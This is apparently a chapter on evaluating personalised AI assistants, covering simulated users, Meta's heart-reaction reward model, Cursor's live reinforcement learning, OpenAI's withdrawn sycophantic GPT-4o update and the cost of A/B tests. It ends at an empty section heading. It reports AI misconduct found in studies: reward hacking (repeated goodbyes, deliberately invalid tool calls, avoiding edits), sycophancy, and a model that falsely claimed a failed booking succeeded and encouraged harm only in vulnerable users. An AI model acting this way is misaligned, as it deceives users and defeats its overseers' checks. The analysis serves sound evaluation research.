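Simulated users are a compromise between recorded pairs and live feedback. They can judge whatever the system has just written, and they can do so thousands of times without fatigue. But their answers are based on another source, usually a recorded text or a language model's output, and they reproduce its errors.

*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds. Its system, ID-TAP, writes 400 possible descriptions of each user, called personas, from past texts. When the user asks something, ID-TAP picks two personas, writes a response with each and asks which response is better. After ten comparisons, it answers with the persona that scores highest.

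In the experiments, a program makes these choices. One version calculates ROUGE-L, the word-overlap metric, between each response and a held-out target text for the same task. It then chooses at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first response wins) = σ(ROUGE-L of first − ROUGE-L of second).

Because ROUGE-L runs only from 0 to 1, this simulated user's choices are very noisy. A response that scores 0.1 higher than the other wins only 52.5% of the time, and an exact copy of the target would win only 73% of the time against a response that shares nothing with the target. If the simulated user saw the same pair twice, with a gap of 0.1, it would repeat its choice about 50% of the time, compared with 68% for the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

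ID-TAP nevertheless had the highest average ROUGE-L, 0.223, compared with 0.207 for the best alternative. On one set of writing tasks, a version that kept no information between questions still scored 0.764 on a normalised scale, while random responses scored 0.601. Ten answers this noisy seem unlikely to explain such a large gain.

In the second version, a language model sees the target text and picks the response that better achieves the same result. It can recognise a good paraphrase that ROUGE-L would miss, but both versions, like the tests with real titles, still use one existing text as the standard. ID-TAP also came first with other judges and another similarity metric, so the result is less likely to depend on the choice of judge. Mao and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work. Such tests would also show whether users are willing to compare ten pairs of drafts before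 getting an answer.

A simulated user can also be too consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early framework for simulating human feedback, trained reward models on simulated choices and used them for best-of-N sampling. With noise-free choices, results kept improving as the number of candidates grew. When the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, results eventually got worse, as they do with reward models trained on human choices. A developer who tested only with noise-free choices would have missed this decline.

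### Simulated users compared with the people they imitate

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It invited back 530 of the people whose choices PRISM had recorded two years earlier, to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model. The second had been fine-tuned on the choices of all PRISM participants, and the third on the same data with an adjustment for each individual. The fourth received a text about the user in its prompt, in some cases a preference description written by GPT-4o. Unlike the raters in Zhang and colleagues' study, these participants judged for themselves.

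The raters liked the individually adjusted model best, but scored it only about 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than the generic model, which was trained on everyone's choices. The models with a text in the prompt did worse than the generic model, largely because their responses were shorter. Those with a GPT-4o description averaged 59, compared with 65 for the individually adjusted model.

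Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and self-described values and preferences. In one condition, it ranked the four conversations the real person had held. In the other, it held its own conversations first.

| Who ranked the models | Kendall's tau with the person's ranking | Equivalent pair accuracy | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
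| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The pair accuracies follow from the definition of tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The third row compares each person's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same session. It shows how much people contradict themselves within minutes, so it isn't directly comparable with the three-day repeat test.

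Averaged over all participants, the simulation's estimates of the four models' popularity had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the human results. Individual errors largely cancel in an average, and with only four models, getting the large differences right is enough for a high correlation. However, when GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked the model trained on everyone's choices above the individually adjusted one, the reverse of the human result. This was the only comparison that isolated the value of adapting to the individual. The human difference was small, so the reversal may have been due to chance, but improvements in preference inference are often small too.

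Some of the simulation's errors come from the order in which the models were listed and have little to do with taste. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as best in 45% of trials and the model listed last in only 7%. Real participants were close to the expected 25% for every position. The order was random, so GPT-4o's bias averages out across participants, but it makes any single ranking much less reliable.

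The simulated conversations also covered different topics. GPT-4o tended to raise general policy questions such as universal basic income, while people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. GPT-4o was far more agreeable than the people it was imitating. A grading model scored the models' responses in the simulated conversations as more flattering and more opinionated than those in the real ones. So even a simulated user with perfect judgement would have rated responses that the real user would not have received.

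Kirk and colleagues point out that they tested a widely used but fairly simple kind of simulation. GPT-4o is also now an old model, but newer judges have had trouble predicting real users' preferences too. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers who used a personalised system that writes research reports said which parts they liked. Four language-model judges received the same papers and notes as the users, plus six examples, and predicted the users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common answer.

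Inconsistent users are only a small part of the explanation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model judge with access to the user's memories predicted 59.6% of the choices in which the user found one response much better. The 74% repeat agreement on such choices implies that about 15% of the labels are wrong. Correcting for this raises the judge's accuracy only to about 64%. A reward model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%, or about 83% after the same correction. The judge was also considerably more likely than the users to favour responses that used the memories.

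## Meta's Love reactions: an offline predictor tested on live users

A company with millions of users can check an offline score against what those users do, as Meta did in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's message with a heart. They then compared its scores with the results of A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a system and compare their behaviour. The scores predicted the results very closely. But when the researchers trained a chatbot to raise the score, it also began to say goodbye for no reason.

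### Why Meta chose the heart

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do this for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was clearly positive, common enough to train on and related to long-term satisfaction. They measured satisfaction by whether new users were still active in their second week. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

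The link with retention is weaker than it sounds, because 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of Love reactions. People who give Love reactions may also be more enthusiastic to begin with.

The training data consisted of a million responses, each with up to ten turns of conversation and a label showing whether the user left a heart. The researchers oversampled responses with hearts, which made up 100,000 of the total. Collecting that many at the normal rate takes about 100 million messages. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to estimate the probability of a heart, a score called P[Love]. Because of the oversampling, the scores are far too high to be read as live probabilities. One chatbot averaged 0.022, more than 20 times the real rate, so the score is only useful for comparisons.

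### One reaction instead of a pair

A heart concerns a single response, unlike the choice in a held-out pair, so nobody knows how the user would have reacted to a different one. A missing heart is weak evidence of what the user thought, since people leave no reaction to most of the answers they like. But the label comes from the person the response was written for, during ordinary use of the system.

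Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn to rank responses from such single labels. They took a public dataset of preference pairs and kept one random response from each pair, labelled as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these responses was only about 3% less accurate on held-out pairs than one trained on the complete pairs. But the labels came from annotators who had compared two responses, so they were probably less noisy than Love reactions, which users may give in response to the whole conversation.

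On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it gave a random response with a heart a higher score than a random response without one 85% of the time. AUROC resembles pair accuracy, except that the two responses usually come from different users and conversations. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a model could score well by detecting the topic, even if it couldn't pick the better of two answers to the same question.

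### Ten chatbots, one set of prompts

The comparison with A/B tests does not use this shortcut. Han and colleagues had ten versions of the chatbot respond to the same 10,000 prompts and calculated each version's average P[Love] score. They compared these scores with the change in Love reactions when real users had tried each version. The Pearson correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean all ten points lie on a straight line.

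Although Meta tested only ten versions, a correlation this high is very unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat the versions as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. The evidence for Personalized RewardBench was much weaker. Much of the difference is probably because Meta's researchers fitted the score to the same signal that the A/B tests measured, and averaged it over thousands of prompts, so that errors on individual responses could cancel out.

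The published chart has no numbers on its axes, so it's unclear whether the score could separate two versions that differ by only a few percent. Han and colleagues also warn that some signals are much harder to predict, especially long-term ones such as retention. And a fixed set of prompts can't show whether users would start asking a new model different questions. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) proposes using past data to estimate whether such a change could reverse the ranking, and running a live test unless a reversal can be ruled out.

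The main limitation of P[Love] for preference inference is that it predicts the average reaction across users. Its input includes the current conversation but no description of the user. A new version that delights half the users and irritates the other half could have the same average as one that changes nothing. A developer could still use the same method by running A/B tests on several versions of a preference-inference system and checking whether those with higher pair accuracy do better with live users.

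### What happened when Meta optimised the score

Han and colleagues next trained three chatbots that differed only in how much weight P[Love] had in their training. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested the chatbots on real users, with a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
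| Increase in score over baseline | – | 18% | 33% |
| Increase in live Love reactions | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The offline score correctly predicted the direction of the live gains and roughly predicted their size. Because hearts are so rare, the moderate version's gain amounts to about 97 extra hearts per million prompts, with a confidence interval of 1% to 19%. The aggressive version's interval is 19% to 37%. Each version's increase in offline score falls inside its interval, though its live gain was smaller.

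The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 0.25. Han and colleagues report this as a 16% loss, but scores from a reward model trained on pairs have no fixed zero point, so the percentage means little. If the score follows the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but modest drop in helpfulness.

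The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The aggressive chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

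However, the word "bye" itself can't account for much of the live gain. If messages containing it still received twice the usual number of hearts, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the remaining 26 points probably came from the responses' more cheerful tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

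The A/B test could confirm that P[Love] predicts Love reactions, but it would not have revealed the problem on its own, because the aggressive version received more of those reactions. Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading responses. They also found that P[Love] was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. They recommend using it to decide on releases only together with separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

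### When a good predictor stops predicting

The correlation of 0.95 came from past experiments, and a later Meta study shows why such agreement may not last. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return to an AI assistant within six hours. They used it to score the assistant's responses on 4,832 fixed examples and compared the scores with engagement over seven days in A/B tests.

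The classifier's score clearly predicted the wrong direction in only eight of 286 early comparisons. In the next batch of 90, it made 32 clear predictions, none of which was correct. The researchers had already fitted a calibrated score to earlier A/B results, combining the classifier's score with three other inputs. They tested both scores on another 113 comparisons, without changing the calibrated score's formula. Of these comparisons, 68 had a statistically significant live result.

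| | Classifier alone | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear predictions | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| Live result not significant | 17 | 17 |

This is a large improvement, and the researchers made every prediction before the corresponding experiment began. But most of the improvement comes from one of the added inputs, whether the new model belongs to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. All 31 errors occurred when the two models came from different tiers. Within a tier, the calibrated score got 25 of the 33 significant results right and the classifier alone got 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers mostly need help with within-tier comparisons, such as choosing between two checkpoints of the same model.

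Li, Nath and colleagues also compared their calibrated score with five other offline evaluators the company used, including models used as judges. They scored each one by F1, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of real differences found. The calibrated score reached 72%, and the best of the other five reached 47%. Calibrating against live results therefore seems well worth the effort, as long as developers keep repeating it. The researchers stress that engagement is not the same as user welfare, since someone may return within six hours because the first answer didn't help.

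### Meta's chat characters

Meta also tried reaction predictors on the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) conclude that these predictors are unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. Users often give a thumbs up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so training on these reactions teaches a model not to ask. They also give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the predictor can encourage sycophancy. Some kinds of conversation attract more positive reactions than others, and a reaction may reflect an earlier message rather than the latest one.

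The team therefore relied mainly on annotators' choices between pairs of responses and used A/B tests to check each new version. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The exception, version 12, had looked the best offline. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but active users engaged 2.9% less. On internal prompts, its win rate was only 43.7%, which could have served as a warning. Nie and colleagues now try to keep the win rate below 65%, a sensible precaution that rests largely on this one failure.

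The held-out pairs also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 correctly ranked 72.5% of held-out pairs from that batch, but only 57.2% of pairs from the batch of 18 October. A new reward model trained on the October data reached 72.1% on the October pairs. The chatbot and its users may both have changed, so the drop doesn't prove that people's tastes shifted within a month. Whatever the cause, a developer who kept testing on the September pairs would have overestimated the older model's accuracy on the October pairs by about 15 percentage points.

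Recent prompts were also better for training. In an A/B test, a chatbot trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version had 10.6% more engagement per active user than one trained on prompts from earlier versions.

### Training on users' reactions within hours

Other companies train on production feedback much more often. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can release a new version of its coding model Composer every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Daily Dose of DS dates the post to March 2026. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs it through recorded tests before release. In A/B tests, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may explain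 some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file, so the model began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The Love-trained chatbots, by contrast, asked fewer questions after training, so the side effects depend on which reaction a company rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make reward hacking harder to get away with, but Cursor discovered through its own monitoring that Composer was avoiding edits.

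Acceptance rates also need careful interpretation. For its code-completion model Tab, Cursor reports a 28% higher acceptance rate with 21% fewer suggestions. If the number of opportunities was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (1.28 × 0.79 ≈ 1.01). They benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to reject, but the model didn't supply useful code more often.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent trained a completion model on the code that users eventually left in place after accepting, correcting or ignoring a suggestion. Over five months of improvements, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The AI-written share of users' code also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the model wasn't simply making fewer suggestions. Because these are changes over time rather than the result of a single A/B test, other changes to the product or its users could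 have contributed. *AIGQ* (2026) reports an A/B test of the updates themselves, for search suggestions on the shopping site Taobao. Over ten days, daily training on clicks raised the click rate.

Live feedback can also show effects that don't come from the model's responses. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's researchers kept the same model but stopped the editor from showing suggestions that a developer had already ignored. Dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4%. In a separate test, a new model combined with editor changes reduced them by 10.1%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Held-out pairs would not have shown the larger improvement, because the model's suggestions had not changed.

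## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: when live feedback also misleads

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after a live test in which users seemed to like it. Four days after the release began, the company started to withdraw it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

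### How OpenAI built, tested and withdrew the update

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reinforcement learning reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

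Small changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a candid response 4 points above a flattering one. A change that adds 3 points to the flattering response's score leaves the candid response ahead, as does another that adds 2. Together, the two changes put the flattering response ahead by 1 point.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. The case therefore doesn't prove that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy, although OpenAI considers it a likely contributor.

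Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, whose thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It chose to release the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call.

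The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

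### A missing test and a misleading one

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of the tests required before release tracked sycophancy. Good results in mathematics could not have revealed the problem, because a model can flatter its users and still solve equations. This failure is fairly simple to fix, since developers can add a test for a fault once they know about it.

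The A/B test failed for a different reason. It measured approval, which sycophancy tends to increase. Testing more users would only have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much they liked the new version, and made the release look better justified. Thumbs ratings were also both a reward in training and a measure of success, so the test was not an independent check. Meta's test of its Love-trained chatbots had the same problem.

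The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, perhaps because they had to judge whether the model behaved as it should, not just whether they enjoyed talking to it. OpenAI has not published the A/B results, so outsiders can't tell how much users preferred the new version or whether some groups disliked it.

### Few users leave a rating

Thumbs ratings are rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, they rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), or about one rating for every two developers. At this rate, an average developer would need more than four and a half years to leave as many ratings as a PRISM user has preference pairs.

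The people who respond are also unlikely to be typical. According to the literature review in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), explicit feedback tends to come from more expressive users. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), researchers gave participants imagined problems with a chatbot and watched how they tried to report them. Participants readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful answers, but when the problem seemed serious or harmful, some first looked for a way to report it or contact customer support. Thumbs data may therefore miss some of the most serious failures.

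Unequal response rates can badly distort the result. Let s be the share of responses that satisfy users, and suppose dissatisfied users are k times as likely to leave a rating. Then

share of positive ratings = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates a system in which 62.5% of responses are satisfactory and dissatisfied users are up to ten times as likely to leave a rating. If they were ten times as likely, only 14% of the ratings would be positive.

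An A/B test can still rank two versions correctly if k is the same for both, because both are then distorted in the same direction. But a new version can change who leaves ratings. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with a candid version and 65% with a flattering one, and dissatisfied users rate 2% of responses in both groups. If satisfied users rate 1% of the candid responses but 2% of the flattering ones, 54% of the candid version's ratings are positive, compared with 65% of the flattering version's. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because users decide whether to rate a response after seeing it.

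Users' follow-up messages provide more feedback than thumbs ratings. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify developers' follow-up messages and found sentiment in about 8% of all turns (about 7% negative and 1% positive), over 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. *WildReward* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in 10,000 examples from WildChat, where 17% of follow-up messages contained negative feedback and 82% contained no explicit feedback. Negative feedback is more common partly because users who want a better answer have to say what was wrong, while satisfied users can just move on.

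These reactions aren't always a good guide to quality. Some users in WildChat complained when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that some users in Chatbot Arena praised a model for going along with attempts to make it break its safety rules. When the researchers used the content of users' complaints to improve a model, it did better on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones.

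### Approval now and benefit later

Even if every user left a rating, the ratings would only record what users thought at that moment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence that this can differ from what is good for them. In one of its three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it in a live chat with an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned them to an agreeable model that endorsed their behaviour or a critical one that did not. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

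| | Effect of the agreeable model, in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −10% |
| Rating of the responses' quality | +0.46 | +9% |
| Intention to use the model again | +0.61 | +13% |

An A/B test that measured only the last two rows would have favoured the agreeable model. Intention to return rose along with the quality rating, so replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with how often users come back might not solve the problem.

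The experiment doesn't establish that the critical model was better for everyone. Some participants may have been in the right, and there was no neutral model for comparison. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes where readers of a Reddit forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects were in the same direction and larger. But all three experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone went on to apologise or save a friendship.

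Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to analyse more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

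The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". This suggests that harm lowers thumbs ratings only when the user has recognised it. The lower approval is partly a result of the method, though, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret.

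Sharma and colleagues could not observe how the same users would have rated a different response, so the higher approval may have other causes. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

Held-out pairs have the same weakness if users choose between two responses immediately after reading them. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential to undermine the user's judgement. A preference description inferred from a user's immediate choices might correctly include that she likes to be told she is right. A judging model using that description would then score well on her held-out pairs by picking the flattering response.

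### When the system changes the user

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment rated the agreeable model higher and, after one conversation, were also more convinced that they had been right. This is a problem for online reward, which treats the user's preferences as fixed. The same person might consider an agreeable response unhelpful before the conversation and fair afterwards, but live feedback records only the later opinion.

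If a system can change how users rate it, training on their ratings can teach it to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), five months before the GPT-4o update. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings of its own responses.

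In one scenario, the model had to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it and give better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, and many more users went ahead.

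In a therapy-like scenario, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, giving the others appropriate advice. The average rating from all users would not have revealed the problem, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

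Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so it isn't surprising that the model learned some. They admit that the scenario about harmful choices is unrealistic. The model's targeting of vulnerable users is the more important result for preference inference, because a system that adapts to individuals necessarily has information about them. Later evidence from real users supports only the milder findings. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o after adding users' ratings to the model's training, but it did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

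Held-out pairs that predate the system have an advantage here.

### What live users can still reveal

Although the A/B test misled OpenAI, live use exposed the fault. The company monitored early usage and user feedback after the release, and within about two days it had seen enough to act. It doesn't say which signals led it to do so. A set of old response pairs might not have included any responses like the new model's.

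Live use also shows what people currently ask. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Held-out pairs collected a year earlier would have contained too few of the conversations in which sycophancy can do the most harm.

Following the same users over time provides information that a single choice can't. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of developers' messages over four weeks with whether they used the assistant in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, so tone only weakly predicts whether a user will return. But developers who stopped using the assistant had tended to write more negative messages, and a company can read those messages to find out what went wrong. The regret that Sharma and colleagues found also came from what users wrote after acting on the advice.

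### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI announced it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with the model's behaviour, even if the A/B results looked good. It planned an extra test phase with volunteers for some updates. In its first post, it had said it was revising its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain how it would measure this.

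The software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first post as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The posts describe plans and contain no results from the new evaluations. Cheng and colleagues later reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions, on average, 49% more often than people did. That average covers several companies' models, so it can't show whether OpenAI's changes worked.

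Their study does show that an offline test can detect what approval ratings miss. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum, all ones where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The test needs no live users, and a model can't improve its score by pleasing the poster.

The forum's readers may share biases, and a general test can miss a model that flatters only certain people. Developers of a system that personalises its answers could repeat the same questions with different preference descriptions and check whether the verdict changes as well as the tone.

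## Recommender systems: what live experiments cost and how well offline tests predict them

Recommender systems choose which films, songs, products or news stories to show each user. Like personalised assistants, they infer what a person likes from past behaviour, but they pick from existing items instead of writing something new. Companies and researchers have compared offline and live tests of these systems for more than a decade, so recommendation has the longest record of how well offline results predict live ones.

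*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio et al., 2026) cites a review in which more than 70% of published recommender studies relied on offline tests. Companies also start with offline tests but rarely rely on them alone.

### From many ideas to a few live tests

Schultzberg and Ottens (2024), in *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems*, describe the usual sequence using the example of a search system like the one they work on at Spotify. A team picks a problem, such as a type of search that often fails, and builds a new version of the system. It then checks that the version meets conditions any good version must meet. For example, a search system for music and podcasts should never return only music. Versions that fail go back to the design stage, and only those that pass reach an A/B test.

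The first checks require no guesses about what users will like. The team uses stored searches to reconstruct what the new version would have shown, then counts how many results change and by how much. If the only searches that change are ones that already worked, the success rate can't go up. A developer of preference inference could similarly check whether new preference descriptions change an assistant's responses. If the responses stay practically the same, there is no reason to ask users about the new descriptions.

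Predicting users' reactions from stored data comes next and depends on much stronger assumptions, so Schultzberg and Ottens advise using these predictions mainly to reject versions and using a live test to decide whether to release one.

Even an inaccurate offline test can save a lot of work, because most ideas fail. Several large technology companies report that only 10 to 20% of theirs succeed. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which 20 are good, and an offline test that passes 80% of the good ideas and 30% of the others. It passes 16 good ideas and 24 others, so the team runs 40 A/B tests instead of 100, or 2.5 per success instead of 5. But the offline test also rejects four good ideas, and the team never finds out which ones.

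### What a live test costs

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* that an offline check of a new search ranking at Airbnb takes one or two hours, while an A/B test takes weeks. Airbnb's users generally travel only twice a year and may search for several days before booking, so bookings accumulate slowly. Even a service with many daily users needs at least a week for an A/B test, because people behave differently on different days and the most active users enter an experiment first. Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2026) write in *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* that a test needs millions of users to detect a small effect.

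A standard approximation gives the number of users each version needs:

users per version ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d².

Here p is the current satisfaction rate and d is the smallest change the test should detect. The 16 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d: 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 16. If 10% of users currently say they are satisfied, the requirements are:

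| Change to detect | Users per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 3,600 |
| 10% to 11% | 14,400 |
| 10% to 10.2% | 360,000 |
| 10% to 10.1% | 1,440,000 |

Halving the change that a live experiment needs to detect quadruples the number of users required. Rare reactions also require large samples. Users of Meta's chatbot leave a heart on about one message in a thousand, so detecting a 10% relative increase would take about 1.6 million messages per version.

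By comparison, if a method ranks 65% of 3,000 held-out pairs correctly, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 3,000), or 0.87 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points. The test needs no new users, and a computer can finish it in an afternoon.

Live tests need hundreds of thousands of users because they are used to detect much smaller differences, not because a live reaction is less informative than a recorded choice. With 3,000 users per version, the A/B test would have a similar margin, about 1.5 points on the difference between the two versions. Methods of preference inference often differ by several points in pair accuracy, whereas Zhang, Gao and colleagues note that each improvement to a mature product tends to have a small effect.

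Reusing held-out pairs saves much more. Comparing 16 methods live, at 360,000 users each, would take 5.8 million users, while the same 3,000 pairs can test all 16 methods and any later ones. Reuse also makes repeated scoring during training practical, where AlignXplore would otherwise have needed 28,000 live reactions.

Reusing the same pairs to compare many methods tends to overstate the winner's accuracy, because the best of many scores is partly luck. If 20 methods all had a true accuracy of 65% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 66.6% on average. Methods tested on the same pairs tend to make some of the same errors, which reduces the effect, but a developer should still confirm the winner on fresh pairs.

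Live tests also put users at risk, since half of the participants typically get a version that is probably no better and may be worse. Airbnb once tested a ranking that moved a random listing to the top of the results, and the A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion. Companies can limit such harm with sequential tests, which let them check the results repeatedly and stop early. Schultzberg and Ottens recommend these tests for detecting harm but not for measuring success, because a test that stops at the first significant result overestimates the effect on average.

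A live experiment needs fewer users if the analysis leaves out those who would have seen the same results under both versions. Suppose a change affects 5% of users. If the analysis includes everyone, the average effect is a twentieth as large, so the test needs 400 times as many users as it would if the change affected everyone. If the analysis includes only affected users, the test needs to enrol 20 times as many. To identify affected users, the system must work out what the other version would have shown each user. A 1% improvement among the affected 5% is only a 0.05% improvement overall.

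### Why more pairs don't remove bias

The margin of 1.7 points covers only random error. Suppose a method ranks 65% of recorded pairs correctly but would rank only 58% correctly if both responses came from the current assistant, because the recorded responses are easier to tell apart. Increasing the number of pairs from 3,000 to 300,000 shrinks the margin from 1.7 to 0.17 points, but the estimate stays at about 65%, which is 7 points too high. The typical total error hardly changes, from 7.05 to 7.00 points, even though the smaller margin makes the developer much more confident in the estimate.

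If every method loses the same 7 points, the ranking of methods is still correct, which is often all a developer needs. The ranking may be wrong if the bias favours some methods over others.

### How often offline and live results agreed

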